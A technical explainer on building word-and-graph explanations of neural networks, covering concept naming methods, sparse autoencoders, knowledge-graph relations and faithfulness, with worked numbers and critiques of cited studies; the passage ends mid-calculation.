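# Explaining Neural Networks in Words with Graphs of Learned Concepts and Symbolic Relations

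## What a graph of learned concepts is and what it is meant to explain

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs are good enough. It does not record what any unit or connection is for, so a network can be accurate even though its builders cannot explain its answers. The field of explainable AI tries to explain them.

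One family of methods explains a neural network with a graph. Each node is a concept the network has learned, such as "wheel". Each link joins two concepts, often with a relation that a person can read, such as "part of" or "raises", and a final step turns the graph into sentences. These methods are meant to improve on heat maps, a common kind of explanation for image classifiers, which colour the parts of a picture that mattered most. In *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability*, Alessandra Mileo (2023) gives the example of a heat map that highlights the area around a dog's paw. The heat map doesn't show whether the network responded to the paw's shape, its colour or its surroundings, which a graph could make clear in words.

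A link in the graph can be true of several different things. "Wheels are part of cars" is true of the world, is probably true of the photographs the network learned from, and may hold in a simpler model that researchers fitted to imitate the network. None of this establishes that the network uses wheels when it labels a picture "car".

### Activations, gradients and interventions

A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the units of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each unit multiplies the activations of units in the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and replaces any negative total with zero. An earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. *Zoom In* describes a unit in one of the later layers that responds to cars. Its inputs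 include window detectors, which excite it when they respond at the top of the patch of image it covers, and wheel detectors, which excite it when they respond at the bottom.

A toy version of that unit, with invented numbers and without the positions, looks like this:

car = max(0, 0.8 × wheel + 0.6 × window − 1)

If the wheel and window activations are both 1, the car activation is 0.4. A gradient is the rate at which one value changes when another changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Here the gradient of the car activation is 0.8 for the wheel and 0.6 for the window, so the wheel seems to matter more.

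An intervention changes an internal value directly and then lets the rest of the network run. An ablation is an intervention that sets the value to zero or some neutral level. Ablating either the wheel or the window takes the car activation from 0.4 to 0, because the car unit needs both, so the two matter equally by this measure. Gradients and interventions can disagree more sharply. In a picture with a window and no wheel, the gradient for the wheel is zero, although setting the wheel to full activation would switch the car unit on. Neither measure is wrong, but a graph drawn from gradients may not match one drawn from ablations.

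Interventions also work on real networks. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the units that represented trees in an image generator, and the generated scenes had fewer trees. In another experiment, researchers suppressed or doubled the activations of units in the language model BERT that seemed to store a fact and measured how the model's accuracy on that fact changed.

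### Concepts, links and relations

A concept here is a pattern inside the network that someone can match to a named thing. The pattern may be a single unit, a direction (a weighted combination of units) or a cluster of activations. Single units are often unsuitable because one unit can respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This is partly why researchers now often use sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into less mixed parts.

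The car detector makes a small graph with four nodes: wheel, window, car and dog. Links with positive weights run from wheel to car and from window to car. A weighted link gains a symbolic relation when someone labels it with a named, discrete relation, such as "raises" or "part of". A positive weight is good evidence for "raises" but much weaker evidence for "part of", which is a claim about vehicles rather than the network. The car detector would also justify a logical relation, "car if wheel and window". Olah and colleagues report finding parts of InceptionV1 that compute AND, OR and XOR (one or the other, not both) over visual features.

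A knowledge graph looks much like a graph of learned concepts, but people compile it without reference to the network under study. It is a database of facts stored as triples, such as (wheel, part of, car). Confalonieri and Guizzardi, in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, give two well-known examples: DBpedia, which draws its facts from the information boxes in Wikipedia, and ConceptNet, which merges several dictionaries and databases of general knowledge.

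The fourth node shows how much the two kinds of graph can differ. In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 has no clean car unit and instead spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues believe this saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The graph of learned concepts therefore has a link from car to dog, which no sensible knowledge graph contains. Anyone who drew the graph from general knowledge would get wheel and window right but miss this link.

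### From a network to a sentence

Most of these systems find concepts, link them, name the relations, write the text and test the result against the network, though some skip a stage or change the order. *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN* (Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo, 2024) studies a classifier of human actions, and its example of the class "riding a bike" is small enough to follow in full.

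Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo first matched the network's units to concepts by comparing where each unit responds with where labelled objects appear in a set of annotated images. For each photograph, they kept the ten concepts with the strongest activations. They then looked for a direct connection between every pair of these concepts in a common-sense knowledge graph, which also supplied the name of the relation. They say the resulting relations are candidates that still need checking. Writing the text is trivial at this scale, because each triple of two concepts and their relation already reads as a short sentence. Larger graphs need templates or a language model.

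The check used photographs from another dataset in which people had marked the relation. These were run through the network, and the relation counted as probably learned if both of its concepts were among the ten strongest. In the bicycle example, one relation passed, "wheel is part of a bicycle".

That is fairly weak evidence. The wheel units and the bicycle units are active on the same pictures, but they would also be if the network detected the two separately and never combined them. A stronger test would be to silence the wheel units and check whether the bicycle units, or the score for "riding a bike", change. The paper calls for deeper investigation before anyone concludes how well the network has learned the relations.

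A link can originate in five ways:

- Outside knowledge supplies it, when a database already holds the fact.
- Joint activity suggests it, when two concepts tend to be active on the same inputs or in neighbouring parts of an image.
- Measured influence supports it, when a weight, a gradient or an intervention indicates that one concept changes another.
- A learned rule contains it, when an algorithm fits statements such as "if wheel and not engine, then bicycle" to the network's activations or answers.
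- The model's own design imposes it, when engineers build the network so that its answer has to pass through named concepts.

A graph can be built entirely from outside knowledge before anyone has run the network, whereas measuring influence requires running it. This is the main reason to ask how any graph's links were obtained.

### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the model labelled a particular photograph "riding a bike". A global explanation covers a whole class or the whole model. The same method can give both. In the bicycle example, Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo obtained ten candidate relations from a single photograph. For the class as a whole they obtained three, using the concepts that best separated it from the other classes. Local and global explanations can differ. For the class "reading", few photographs shared even one relation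 with the class-level graph, so generalising from a single photograph would probably have misled a reader.

Explanations also differ in when they are introduced. A post hoc explanation is produced after training, for a network that wasn't designed to give one. The alternative is a model built to reason through concepts, such as a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in July 2026, classified 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning. About 29% extracted symbols from trained networks, 26% injected symbolic knowledge during training, and 45% used mixed designs. The review also found a shift after 2020 from explaining trained networks towards building explanation into the model.

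*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) advises against assuming that a model built this way explains itself correctly, and argues that researchers should test built-in explanations the same way as post hoc ones. Its example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the words of its input. Researchers had treated the weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

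### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph as a Western Grebe, a water bird, and an accompanying system writes that it is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes. This would satisfy a birdwatcher, since the bird in the photograph does have red eyes and they help to identify the species. But the classifier may have responded to the shape of the neck or to the water, and the system would still have written the same sentence. *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), the source of this example, acknowledges this limitation. It calls such a sentence a justification and contrasts it with an introspective explanation, such as "filter 2 has a high activation", which describes the classifier but is of no use to a birdwatcher.

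Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful or the network's answer is correct. Both properties differ from correct reasoning for the task, which does not depend on how any particular model decides, according to a definition by the researcher Camburu quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023).

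A plausible explanation can do harm if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the network reached its output. Mileo mentions a network for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. A system that composed its explanations from medical knowledge would presumably have described the lungs, and a doctor would have had no reason to object. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is both plausible and unfaithful may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

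Asking people whether an explanation is good measures its plausibility, not whether it reflects the model's reasoning. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not test this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had no connection to the model's reasoning.

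Fidelity measures how often a simpler model gives the same output as the network. It is more informative, but two models can agree on every answer and still reach those answers in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They prefer a graded measure of when an explanation is faithful enough to use for a given model, task or type of input.

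Graphs that borrow from a database are especially prone to this problem. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (2019) considers a system that reasons over a knowledge base to write a sentence connecting the features a network detected to the network's final answer. The paper warns that the result explains what the network should have learned, not what it did learn. It proposes keeping the network's answer out of the reasoning and having the system draw its own conclusion from the detected features. The sentence then matches the reasoning, but the system's answer replaces the network's.

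### Where the idea comes from

Graphs of concepts are older than the neural networks they now describe. Richard Richens built a semantic network, a graph of concepts joined by relations, for machine translation at Cambridge in 1956, and M. Ross Quillian and others developed the idea in the 1960s as a model of human memory. A typical entry records that a canary is a bird and that a bird has wings. In the late 1980s two Dutch universities began a project called Knowledge Graphs, which restricted the links to a fixed set of relations, and Google made the name familiar in 2012. All of these graphs recorded what people know. The medical program MYCIN, one of the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, could also list the rules that had led to its diagnosis. There was little doubt that this list was faithful, because the program reached its diagnosis by applying those rules.

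The other origin of these graphs is neural-symbolic integration, the attempt to combine neural networks with logic. It goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that simple threshold units can compute "and", "or" and "not", and that a network of them can reproduce any machine with a finite number of states. In the 1990s, systems such as KBANN turned logical rules into networks that could then learn from data. Bader and Hitzler's *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* (2005) described most of the field as work on a cycle in which researchers put symbolic knowledge into a network, train it on data, and extract what it has learned back into symbols. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) added a step for reasoning with the trained network and treated extraction as the step that provides explanations.

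Mileo proposed a version that involves human experts, in a cycle of five phases. The cycle extracts knowledge from a trained network as graphs and rules, validates that knowledge against common sense and expertise in the field, and generates explanations for the experts. It then maps their feedback onto the validated graphs and rules, and injects some of the result into a new network during training. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment on the full cycle, though parts of it exist. The bicycle study covers extraction and a form of validation, and Ferreira dos Santos (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules*, a doctoral thesis that Mileo supervised, extends the extraction to rules.

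The validation phase seems the most delicate part of the cycle. A link from "portable" to "pneumonia" would conflict with medical knowledge, yet it is the link a radiologist most needs to see. Mileo intends the comparison with expert knowledge to reveal bias and errors, so validation has to flag conflicting links and keep them in the graph. Silently correcting them would make the graph more accurate about pneumonia but less accurate about what the network learned.

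## How the concepts that become nodes are found and named

Before a graph can link "portable" to "pneumonia", someone has to find a pattern inside the network that fits the name "portable". Some researchers start with a unit and look for a name that fits it, while others start with a name and look for a matching pattern. Either way, a wrong name affects every link attached to the node, and the error can be hard to spot because a common-sense database connects names regardless of what the units respond to.

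### Matching units to labelled regions

The best-known early method names single units of an image classifier. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. They ran the images through a network and recorded each unit's activation map, a coarse grid of how strongly the unit responded at each place. For each unit they chose a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of places. They then enlarged the map to the size of the image and marked every pixel above the threshold. The score for a unit and a concept, added up over the whole dataset, is the intersection over union:

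IoU = pixels in both the marked and the labelled regions / pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 10,000 pixels, the regions labelled "wheel" cover 30,000, and 5,000 pixels lie in both. The union is 35,000 pixels, so the score is 5,000/35,000, or about 0.14. The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

That cut-off is low. If the marked and labelled regions cover 10,000 pixels each, an overlap of about 770 pixels is enough, so more than nine tenths of the unit's strongest responses can fall outside the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the value is given without justification, and that only a small fraction of units exceed it even in the most interpretable network tested. A low cut-off is partly justified because a unit marked at 0.5% of places can hardly score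 above 0.05 for something that fills a tenth of the image area, however accurate the unit is. Bau and colleagues also found that other cut-offs changed the number of named units but not how the networks compared with one another.

Human raters checked the method's names for units in AlexNet, an older classifier, trained here to recognise places. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's names and 82% of those written by people. The method did worse there partly because Broden has few words for simple colours and textures.

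Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures that preserved all the information, and the number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%. In this network, at least, single units were much better candidates for names than random mixtures, though a carefully chosen mixture might do better still. The experiment doesn't establish how the network uses the units because, as the 2023 critique points out, Network Dissection does not test whether removing a unit would change how the network handles the concept.

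### Ranking concepts for an image and a class

The thesis by Ferreira dos Santos uses these names to build a graph. Network Dissection matched units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152, an image classifier, to 162 distinct concepts. The thesis then applied the network to Action40, a set of 9,532 photographs of 40 human actions. As in the bicycle study, it ranked a photograph's concepts by activation and a class's concepts by how well they separated that class from the others. The class ranking came from a linear classifier that replaced the network's own final layers, so the ranking describes part of the model that labels the actions. This classifier was correct about 81% of the time.

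To judge the rankings, the thesis compares each photograph's top concepts with those of its class. It calls the result precision:

precision for a class = photographs sharing at least one concept with the class list / all photographs in the class

One shared concept is enough, which makes a match easy when the lists are long. If both lists were random draws of ten from the 162 concepts, the chance of at least one shared concept would be

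1 − C(152, 10) / C(162, 10) ≈ 0.48

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The same calculation gives a baseline for each comparison in the thesis:

| Concepts per photograph | Concepts per class | Match on Action40 | Match for random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 47.05% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 80.10% | 14.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 87.59% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 95.74% | 48.1% |

The thesis presents the 96% figure as an important result. It is well above chance, so the two rankings are clearly related, but a good part of the rise from 47% comes from lengthening the lists. The 47% is arguably more impressive, since it is about fifteen times the random rate. Random lists are also an easy baseline to beat, because concepts such as "person" probably rank high in photographs of almost any action and would match the wrong classes too. A fairer comparison would pair each photograph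 with the lists of the other 39 classes.

A match can mean little, as the class "phoning" shows. About 67% of its photographs counted as matches, but the concepts listed for the class include "screen", "pool table" and "dog", while the most common ones in its photographs include "person", "hand" and "hair". Only "apparel" is on both lists, and neither includes a telephone. For "cutting trees", every photograph matched. Its two lists share "tree" and "snow", which make sense, but also "motorbike" and "bicycle", perhaps because the units with those names also respond to machinery such as chainsaws. If so, the names are wrong for these photographs, and any relation that the thesis's next stage looks up for "motorbike" will be about the wrong object.

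### Directions and clusters

Network Dissection can only name one unit at a time, but a network may spread a concept over many units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, instead looked for concepts as directions in the space of a layer's activations. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which is a flat surface in that space, and points towards the striped examples.

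The vector can be used to measure how sensitive a class is to the concept. The measure is the gradient of the class score, multiplied by the vector:

S = ∇h · v

Suppose a layer has only two units, the gradient of the "zebra" score is (2, −1), and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. Kim and colleagues summarised a class by the fraction of its photographs for which S is positive. This fraction links a concept to a class, but it describes only the effect of small changes because S is based on a gradient.

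The method's weakness is that it produces a vector for any set of photographs, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) treats the vector as varying with the random sample and the classifier's training. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes three further problems: a concept's vectors can have different effects in different layers, overlap with those of other concepts, and depend on where in the image the concept appears.

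The analyst's choice of examples also affects what a node represents. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The vector presumably encoded business suits, which the example photographs of CEOs had in common. If so, a node named "CEO" would largely represent clothing.

Concept activation vectors also require someone to think of the concept in advance. ACE, a later method, avoids this by cutting photographs into segments and clustering similar ones. A cluster of wheels, for example, becomes a candidate concept that a person can name afterwards. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues note in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* that segmentation may lose information and that ACE can miss low-level detail.

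### Names from background knowledge

Dalal and colleagues themselves use concept induction, in which a logical reasoner searches a large hierarchy of concepts for a name. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of scene, such as "kitchen" and "street", and examined the 64 units of its last hidden layer. For each unit they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and those that activated it to at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in each image, and the researchers matched those objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia. The reasoner then looked for a description, such as "crosswalk" or "mountain and bushes", that was true of the strongly activating images and false of the others. It ranked descriptions by coverage:

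coverage = (strong images the description fits + weak images it does not fit) / all images in both sets

The advantage over a neural method is that anyone can trace how the reasoner arrived at its description. But coverage is a poor guide to whether the name is right. Every unit's best description scored at least 0.96, probably in large part because there are so many weak images. With 5 strong images and 995 weak ones, a description that fits no image scores 0.995. One unit's description, "paper towels and jar", scored 0.999, but none of the new images collected for that description activated the unit.

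In the second step, Dalal and colleagues tested each name on new images from a Google Images search and accepted it if more than 80% of them activated the unit. They accepted names for 20 of the 64 units. The unit named "crosswalk" responded to 88.7% of crosswalk images and 28.9% of images for other names, which is a reasonable result. But the rule didn't use the second figure, so it also accepted "building" for a unit that responded to 89.0% of building images and 72.3% of the rest. On a reserved set of images, that unit's activations were not significantly higher for buildings than for other things.

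The researchers also tried two other ways to name the same units. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, to choose from 20,000 common English words. GPT-4, a language model, received the lists of objects and suggested what the strongly activating images had in common. Eight names from CLIP-Dissect and 27 from GPT-4 passed the same 80% rule. For the crosswalk unit, CLIP-Dissect chose "restaurants", which failed, while GPT-4 chose "Street Scene", which passed, with the unit activating for 92.1% of matching images and 29.9% of others.

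So the unit has two acceptable names, "crosswalk" and "street scene", and the test can't distinguish between them because crosswalks are usually in streets. The choice matters for a graph because a knowledge graph could supply "crosswalk is part of street" for a node named "crosswalk", but that relation would be odd for a node that already means "street scene".

### Testing names with generated pictures

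A name based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly may fit few other images. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) warn in *CoSy* that such images may not represent the unit's usual behaviour. To test a name, they use a text-to-image model to generate pictures of the named concept, then compare the unit's activations on those pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. The main score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph does. A perfect name scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.5.

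The researchers first tried the test on output units, whose correct names are known because each stands for one class. Correct names averaged 0.98 to 0.99 across four networks, while random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. They then scored three naming methods on units in the second-to-last layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.78 to 0.95, and INVERT, which picks the label that best separates images by activation, averaged 0.73 to 0.96. MILAN, which writes free descriptions, averaged 0.44 to 0.65, not much better than guessing. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers.

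This ranking may partly reflect how the test is designed. INVERT chooses its names to maximise AUC, the same measure the test uses. MILAN often produced names such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can't draw well, so some of its low scores may be due to the generator. The test's design may also affect the score of *LINE* (2026), a recent naming method evaluated on this benchmark, because *LINE* generates images of candidate concepts in much the same way as the benchmark does.

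A unit with a high score for one concept may also respond to others. Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It should score well under the name "cat face" as long as few of the ordinary photographs show cars, even though that name leaves out the car fronts.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixed meanings. They learn a large dictionary of features and describe every activation with only a few of them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, set out the standard form. If x is the list of activations at one point in the original network, the encoder computes the feature activations a, and the decoder uses them to rebuild x:

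a = max(0, W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The W terms are learned weights and the b terms learned constants. There are usually more features than there are numbers in x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first part penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises the use of features. Take x = (3, 1) and two features that write along the two axes. If only the first feature is active, with value 3, the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the loss is 1 + 3λ. If the second is also active, with value 1, the reconstruction is exact and the loss is 4λ, so using the second feature lowers the loss only if λ is below 1. A larger λ gives descriptions that use fewer features but leave out more of the activation. A common variant, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest-scoring features.

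The features come without names, so researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate a feature most and ask what those texts have in common. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that this describes when a feature is active but not its effect on the model. They instead use the weights to calculate which output words the feature's decoder pushes the model towards. One feature, for example, pushes it towards "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust".

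In two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, about 24% and 26% of features favoured a coherent group of words like this. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so they don't measure how many features are meaningful. A feature that fails may do something else, such as direct the model's attention. There is good causal evidence that the features that pass affect the words they favour. Liu and Deng ablated a sample of them in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and compared each with a failing feature of matched size, active at the same position. Across 16 sets of comparisons, ablating the coherent feature changed the score of its top word more in 88% to 100% of pairs.

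Sparse autoencoders do not remove mixed meanings altogether. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples and ask which sets the features can pick out. A standard feature is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so requiring several features to be active together selects a region with flat sides and no hollows. If poodles lie in the middle of the other dogs in this space, no such combination, however many features it includes, can cover all the other dogs while leaving out the poodles. Zhang and colleagues also point out that mixed meaning depends on human vocabulary, since a feature may detect a single coherent pattern that nobody has a word for.

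### Features that miss what their names cover

A feature named "harmful requests" may be active on only some harmful requests, and you can't find the ones it misses by reading the texts that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu measured how often this happens in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activate it and asked a language model to write ten similar ones, without giving the model a name for the feature. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

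In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2, researchers found 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Poor quality in the new texts does not seem to explain the low sensitivity. Human raters, who didn't know which texts were which, judged 79% of a sample of new texts that had failed to activate their features "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

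Eighty-two out of 1,347 is only about 6%, but Tian and colleagues had first removed rare features and those that stopped responding when their own example texts were shortened. This excluded 79% of features in the largest dictionaries, and those that remained were probably simpler than average. When features have low sensitivity, a node's absence from a graph is weak evidence that the network isn't representing the concept. The network may represent a harmful request even when the feature with that name does not activate.

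Sensitivity also depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations better, but they tend to split a broad feature into several narrower ones. They can also show absorption, in which a general feature stops activating wherever a more specific one does. For example, a "maths" feature may not activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. The same network can therefore give a graph with different nodes and different gaps, depending on the size of the dictionary.

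Absorption makes it especially hard to link general concepts to specific ones, because the features for the two are then rarely active together. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six kinds of sparse autoencoder on image representations from three models. For five of the six, they built a graph by linking a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was. The sixth, H-SAE, has a hierarchy built in. They used 500,000 images to build the graphs and another 500,000 to evaluate them.

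With representations from CLIP, an ordinary Top-K autoencoder gave a graph of about 2,120 features, a third of its dictionary. The specific features were mostly narrower in meaning than the general ones above them, but only about 80 features were at the third level or deeper. One variant, which nests several limits on the number of active features, had about 1,150 of its 3,340 features at those depths. H-SAE had consistent patterns of activity by design, but its hierarchy made little sense, and its supposedly specific features were often more general than their parents. Grandien and colleagues also describe a softer form of absorption, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. This form persisted even in the variants that reduced the ordinary kind. The trends were similar for all three image models, which suggests that they result more from how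 the autoencoders are trained than from the image models themselves.

Some of the links are unexpected. Under "birds", the best variant grouped many kinds of bird, with chickens divided into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also included angels, probably because of their wings. Under "pool", it grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. Grandien and colleagues trace this to CLIP's training on captions, where the same word is used for both swimming pools and billiards. Linking "pool" to both is a mistake as a claim about the world, but it may accurately describe how CLIP organises images.

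## Relations taken from an outside knowledge graph

A relation taken from a knowledge graph may be true of the world without describing the network, whereas CLIP's link from "pool" to billiards is wrong about the world but may describe the model correctly. For example, a wheel is part of a bicycle, but the network may not encode this relation, meaning that nothing in its activations distinguishes a wheel on a bicycle from a wheel near one. Or the network may encode the relation but make little use of it when it computes an answer. The knowledge graph is evidence only that the relation is true, so researchers need a separate test of whether the network encodes and uses it.

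### Looking up the candidates

Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo took their relations from CSKG, a large graph of common-sense facts. Ilievski, Szekely and Zhang built it by merging seven sources (*CSKG*, 2020), including ConceptNet, Wikidata, Roget's thesaurus and Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people marked objects and the relations between them. The graph has about 2.2 million nodes and 6 million links.

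The method pairs the ten top-ranked concepts for a photograph or a class, which gives 45 pairs. For each pair, it finds the CSKG nodes whose names exactly match the concepts and returns every direct link between them. It ignores longer paths, such as one from "wheel" through "vehicle" to "bicycle", because they would add many irrelevant relations and make the search much larger.

The thesis by Ferreira dos Santos uses a photograph from the class "fixing a car" as an example. Its ten concepts were "motorbike", "pot", "wheel", "plant", "bicycle", "case", "metal", "person", "sidewalk" and "hand". The knowledge graph lookup returned 30 candidate relations, some about position, such as "person next to a motorbike", and others about material, such as "bicycle is made of metal". "Car" is not among the ten concepts and the knowledge graph can't add it, so no candidate could mention the thing the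 person is fixing.

For a photograph of someone smoking, the concepts included "bed", "seat", "car" and "bathtub", and the lookup returned some odd candidates, "bed synonym seat" and "bed located in car", along with the more sensible "car has a seat". The synonym may come from Roget's thesaurus, since CSKG includes all of its synonyms. "Bed" and "seat" can both mean a base that something rests on. Units named from pictures of furniture presumably don't have that meaning, but the lookup matches exact names and ignores such differences.

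### Testing the candidates on photographs

Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo tested the candidates on Visual Genome, which has about 101,000 images and 42,000 distinct relations. They preferred it to a language model, which might invent relations and would not supply pictures to run through the network. A candidate passes if both of its concepts are among the network's ten strongest for a photograph in which people had marked a relation between the same two objects. In the thesis, the photograph is first cropped to the part that shows the relation.

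Of the 30 candidates for the car photograph, two passed: "person has a hand" and "wheel is part of a bicycle". A photograph of people applauding also had 30 candidates, of which three passed: "person has a hand", "arm is part of a person" and "arm is part of a chair". The last two use the same "arm" node for a human arm and the arm of a chair. A unit that responds only to human arms might still pass the test for chairs, because people often sit in them.

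The thesis reports totals for Action40 and for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 very small pictures in ten classes:

| Dataset and level | Candidates | Exact matches | Looser matches | Reported as validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action40, classes | 339 | 7 | 51 | 8% |
| Action40, images | 2,495 | 23 | 166 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, classes | 137 | 1 | 15 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, images | 2,176 | 23 | 118 | 3% |

Relations are worded differently in CSKG and Visual Genome, so Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo also used three language-processing tools to find looser matches. The last column counts only relations that passed more than once, a threshold the thesis calls arbitrary.

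The 9% is inconsistent with the other numbers. It would require about 225 of the 2,495 relations, but only 166 (6.7%) are looser matches, and requiring more than one pass can only lower that share. Even if the 23 exact matches are counted separately, the total is only 7.6%. The other three percentages are possible. For example, 8% of 339 is about 27, well below the 51 looser matches. Either the 9% has a different denominator or one of the figures is wrong.

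These percentages also depend on the network less than they seem to. For Action40, the thesis counts 3,434 distinct Visual Genome relations as learned before comparing them with the candidates from CSKG. Only 23 exactly matched an image-level candidate, and looser matching raised this to 166 with no change to the network. Many candidates probably failed because the two databases describe the same fact in different words, or because no photograph could show the relation, as with "bed synonym seat". A failed candidate is therefore weak evidence that the network hasn't learned the relation.

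The test photographs are also not independent of the candidates. Visual Genome contributed about 2.6 million links to CSKG. Ilievski and colleagues stored its relations between objects under one general name, "LocatedNear", and CSKG has a separate column for a source's original wording. Candidates such as "horse standing on concrete" and "bed located behind person" read like picture descriptions and probably came from Visual Genome. If so, finding a photograph that shows such a relation confirms nothing, because the candidate itself came from a photograph. Only the network's activations on the test photograph are new evidence.

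### Coverage

To compare the relations for single photographs with those for a whole class, Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo define coverage:

coverage of a class = photographs sharing at least one relation with the class list / all photographs in the class

"Riding a bike", with "wheel is part of a bicycle" on both lists, had the highest coverage on Action40.

Coverage contains less information about relations than its name suggests. The lookup always returns the same relations for the same two names, and a relation that passes the test counts as learned for every photograph. So a photograph shares a validated relation with its class exactly when both their concept lists include a pair with a validated link. If "wheel is part of a bicycle" is the only such link for a class, coverage is the share of photographs with both "wheel" and "bicycle" in their top ten. Coverage is close to the precision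 measure for concepts, applied to pairs.

Classes without any validated class-level relations may be more useful to a developer. "Fixing a car" had more than 40 different image-level relations but none for the class. One class-level candidate was "car is related to train", and Ferreira dos Santos suggested that the model might treat the two as the same. "Watching TV" also had no class-level relations, probably because the network's concept is named "tvmonitor" while the graph uses "monitor". Coverage doesn't distinguish a possible fault in the model, as in the first case, from a possible fault in the lookup, as in the second.

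Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo write that low coverage might mean the model has missed important relations, but that it could also result from the linear classifier, the concept names or the image quality. On CIFAR-10, where the images are tiny, only "dog" and "bird" had high coverage.

### The missing control

The main weakness of the photograph test is that it includes no pictures of the same two objects in a different relation, so it can't distinguish "part of" from the mere presence of both objects.

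A relation with many photographs could even pass by luck. Suppose the ten strongest concepts were a random draw from the 162 that Network Dissection found. The chance that a particular pair would both be among them is

(10 × 9) / (162 × 161) ≈ 0.0035

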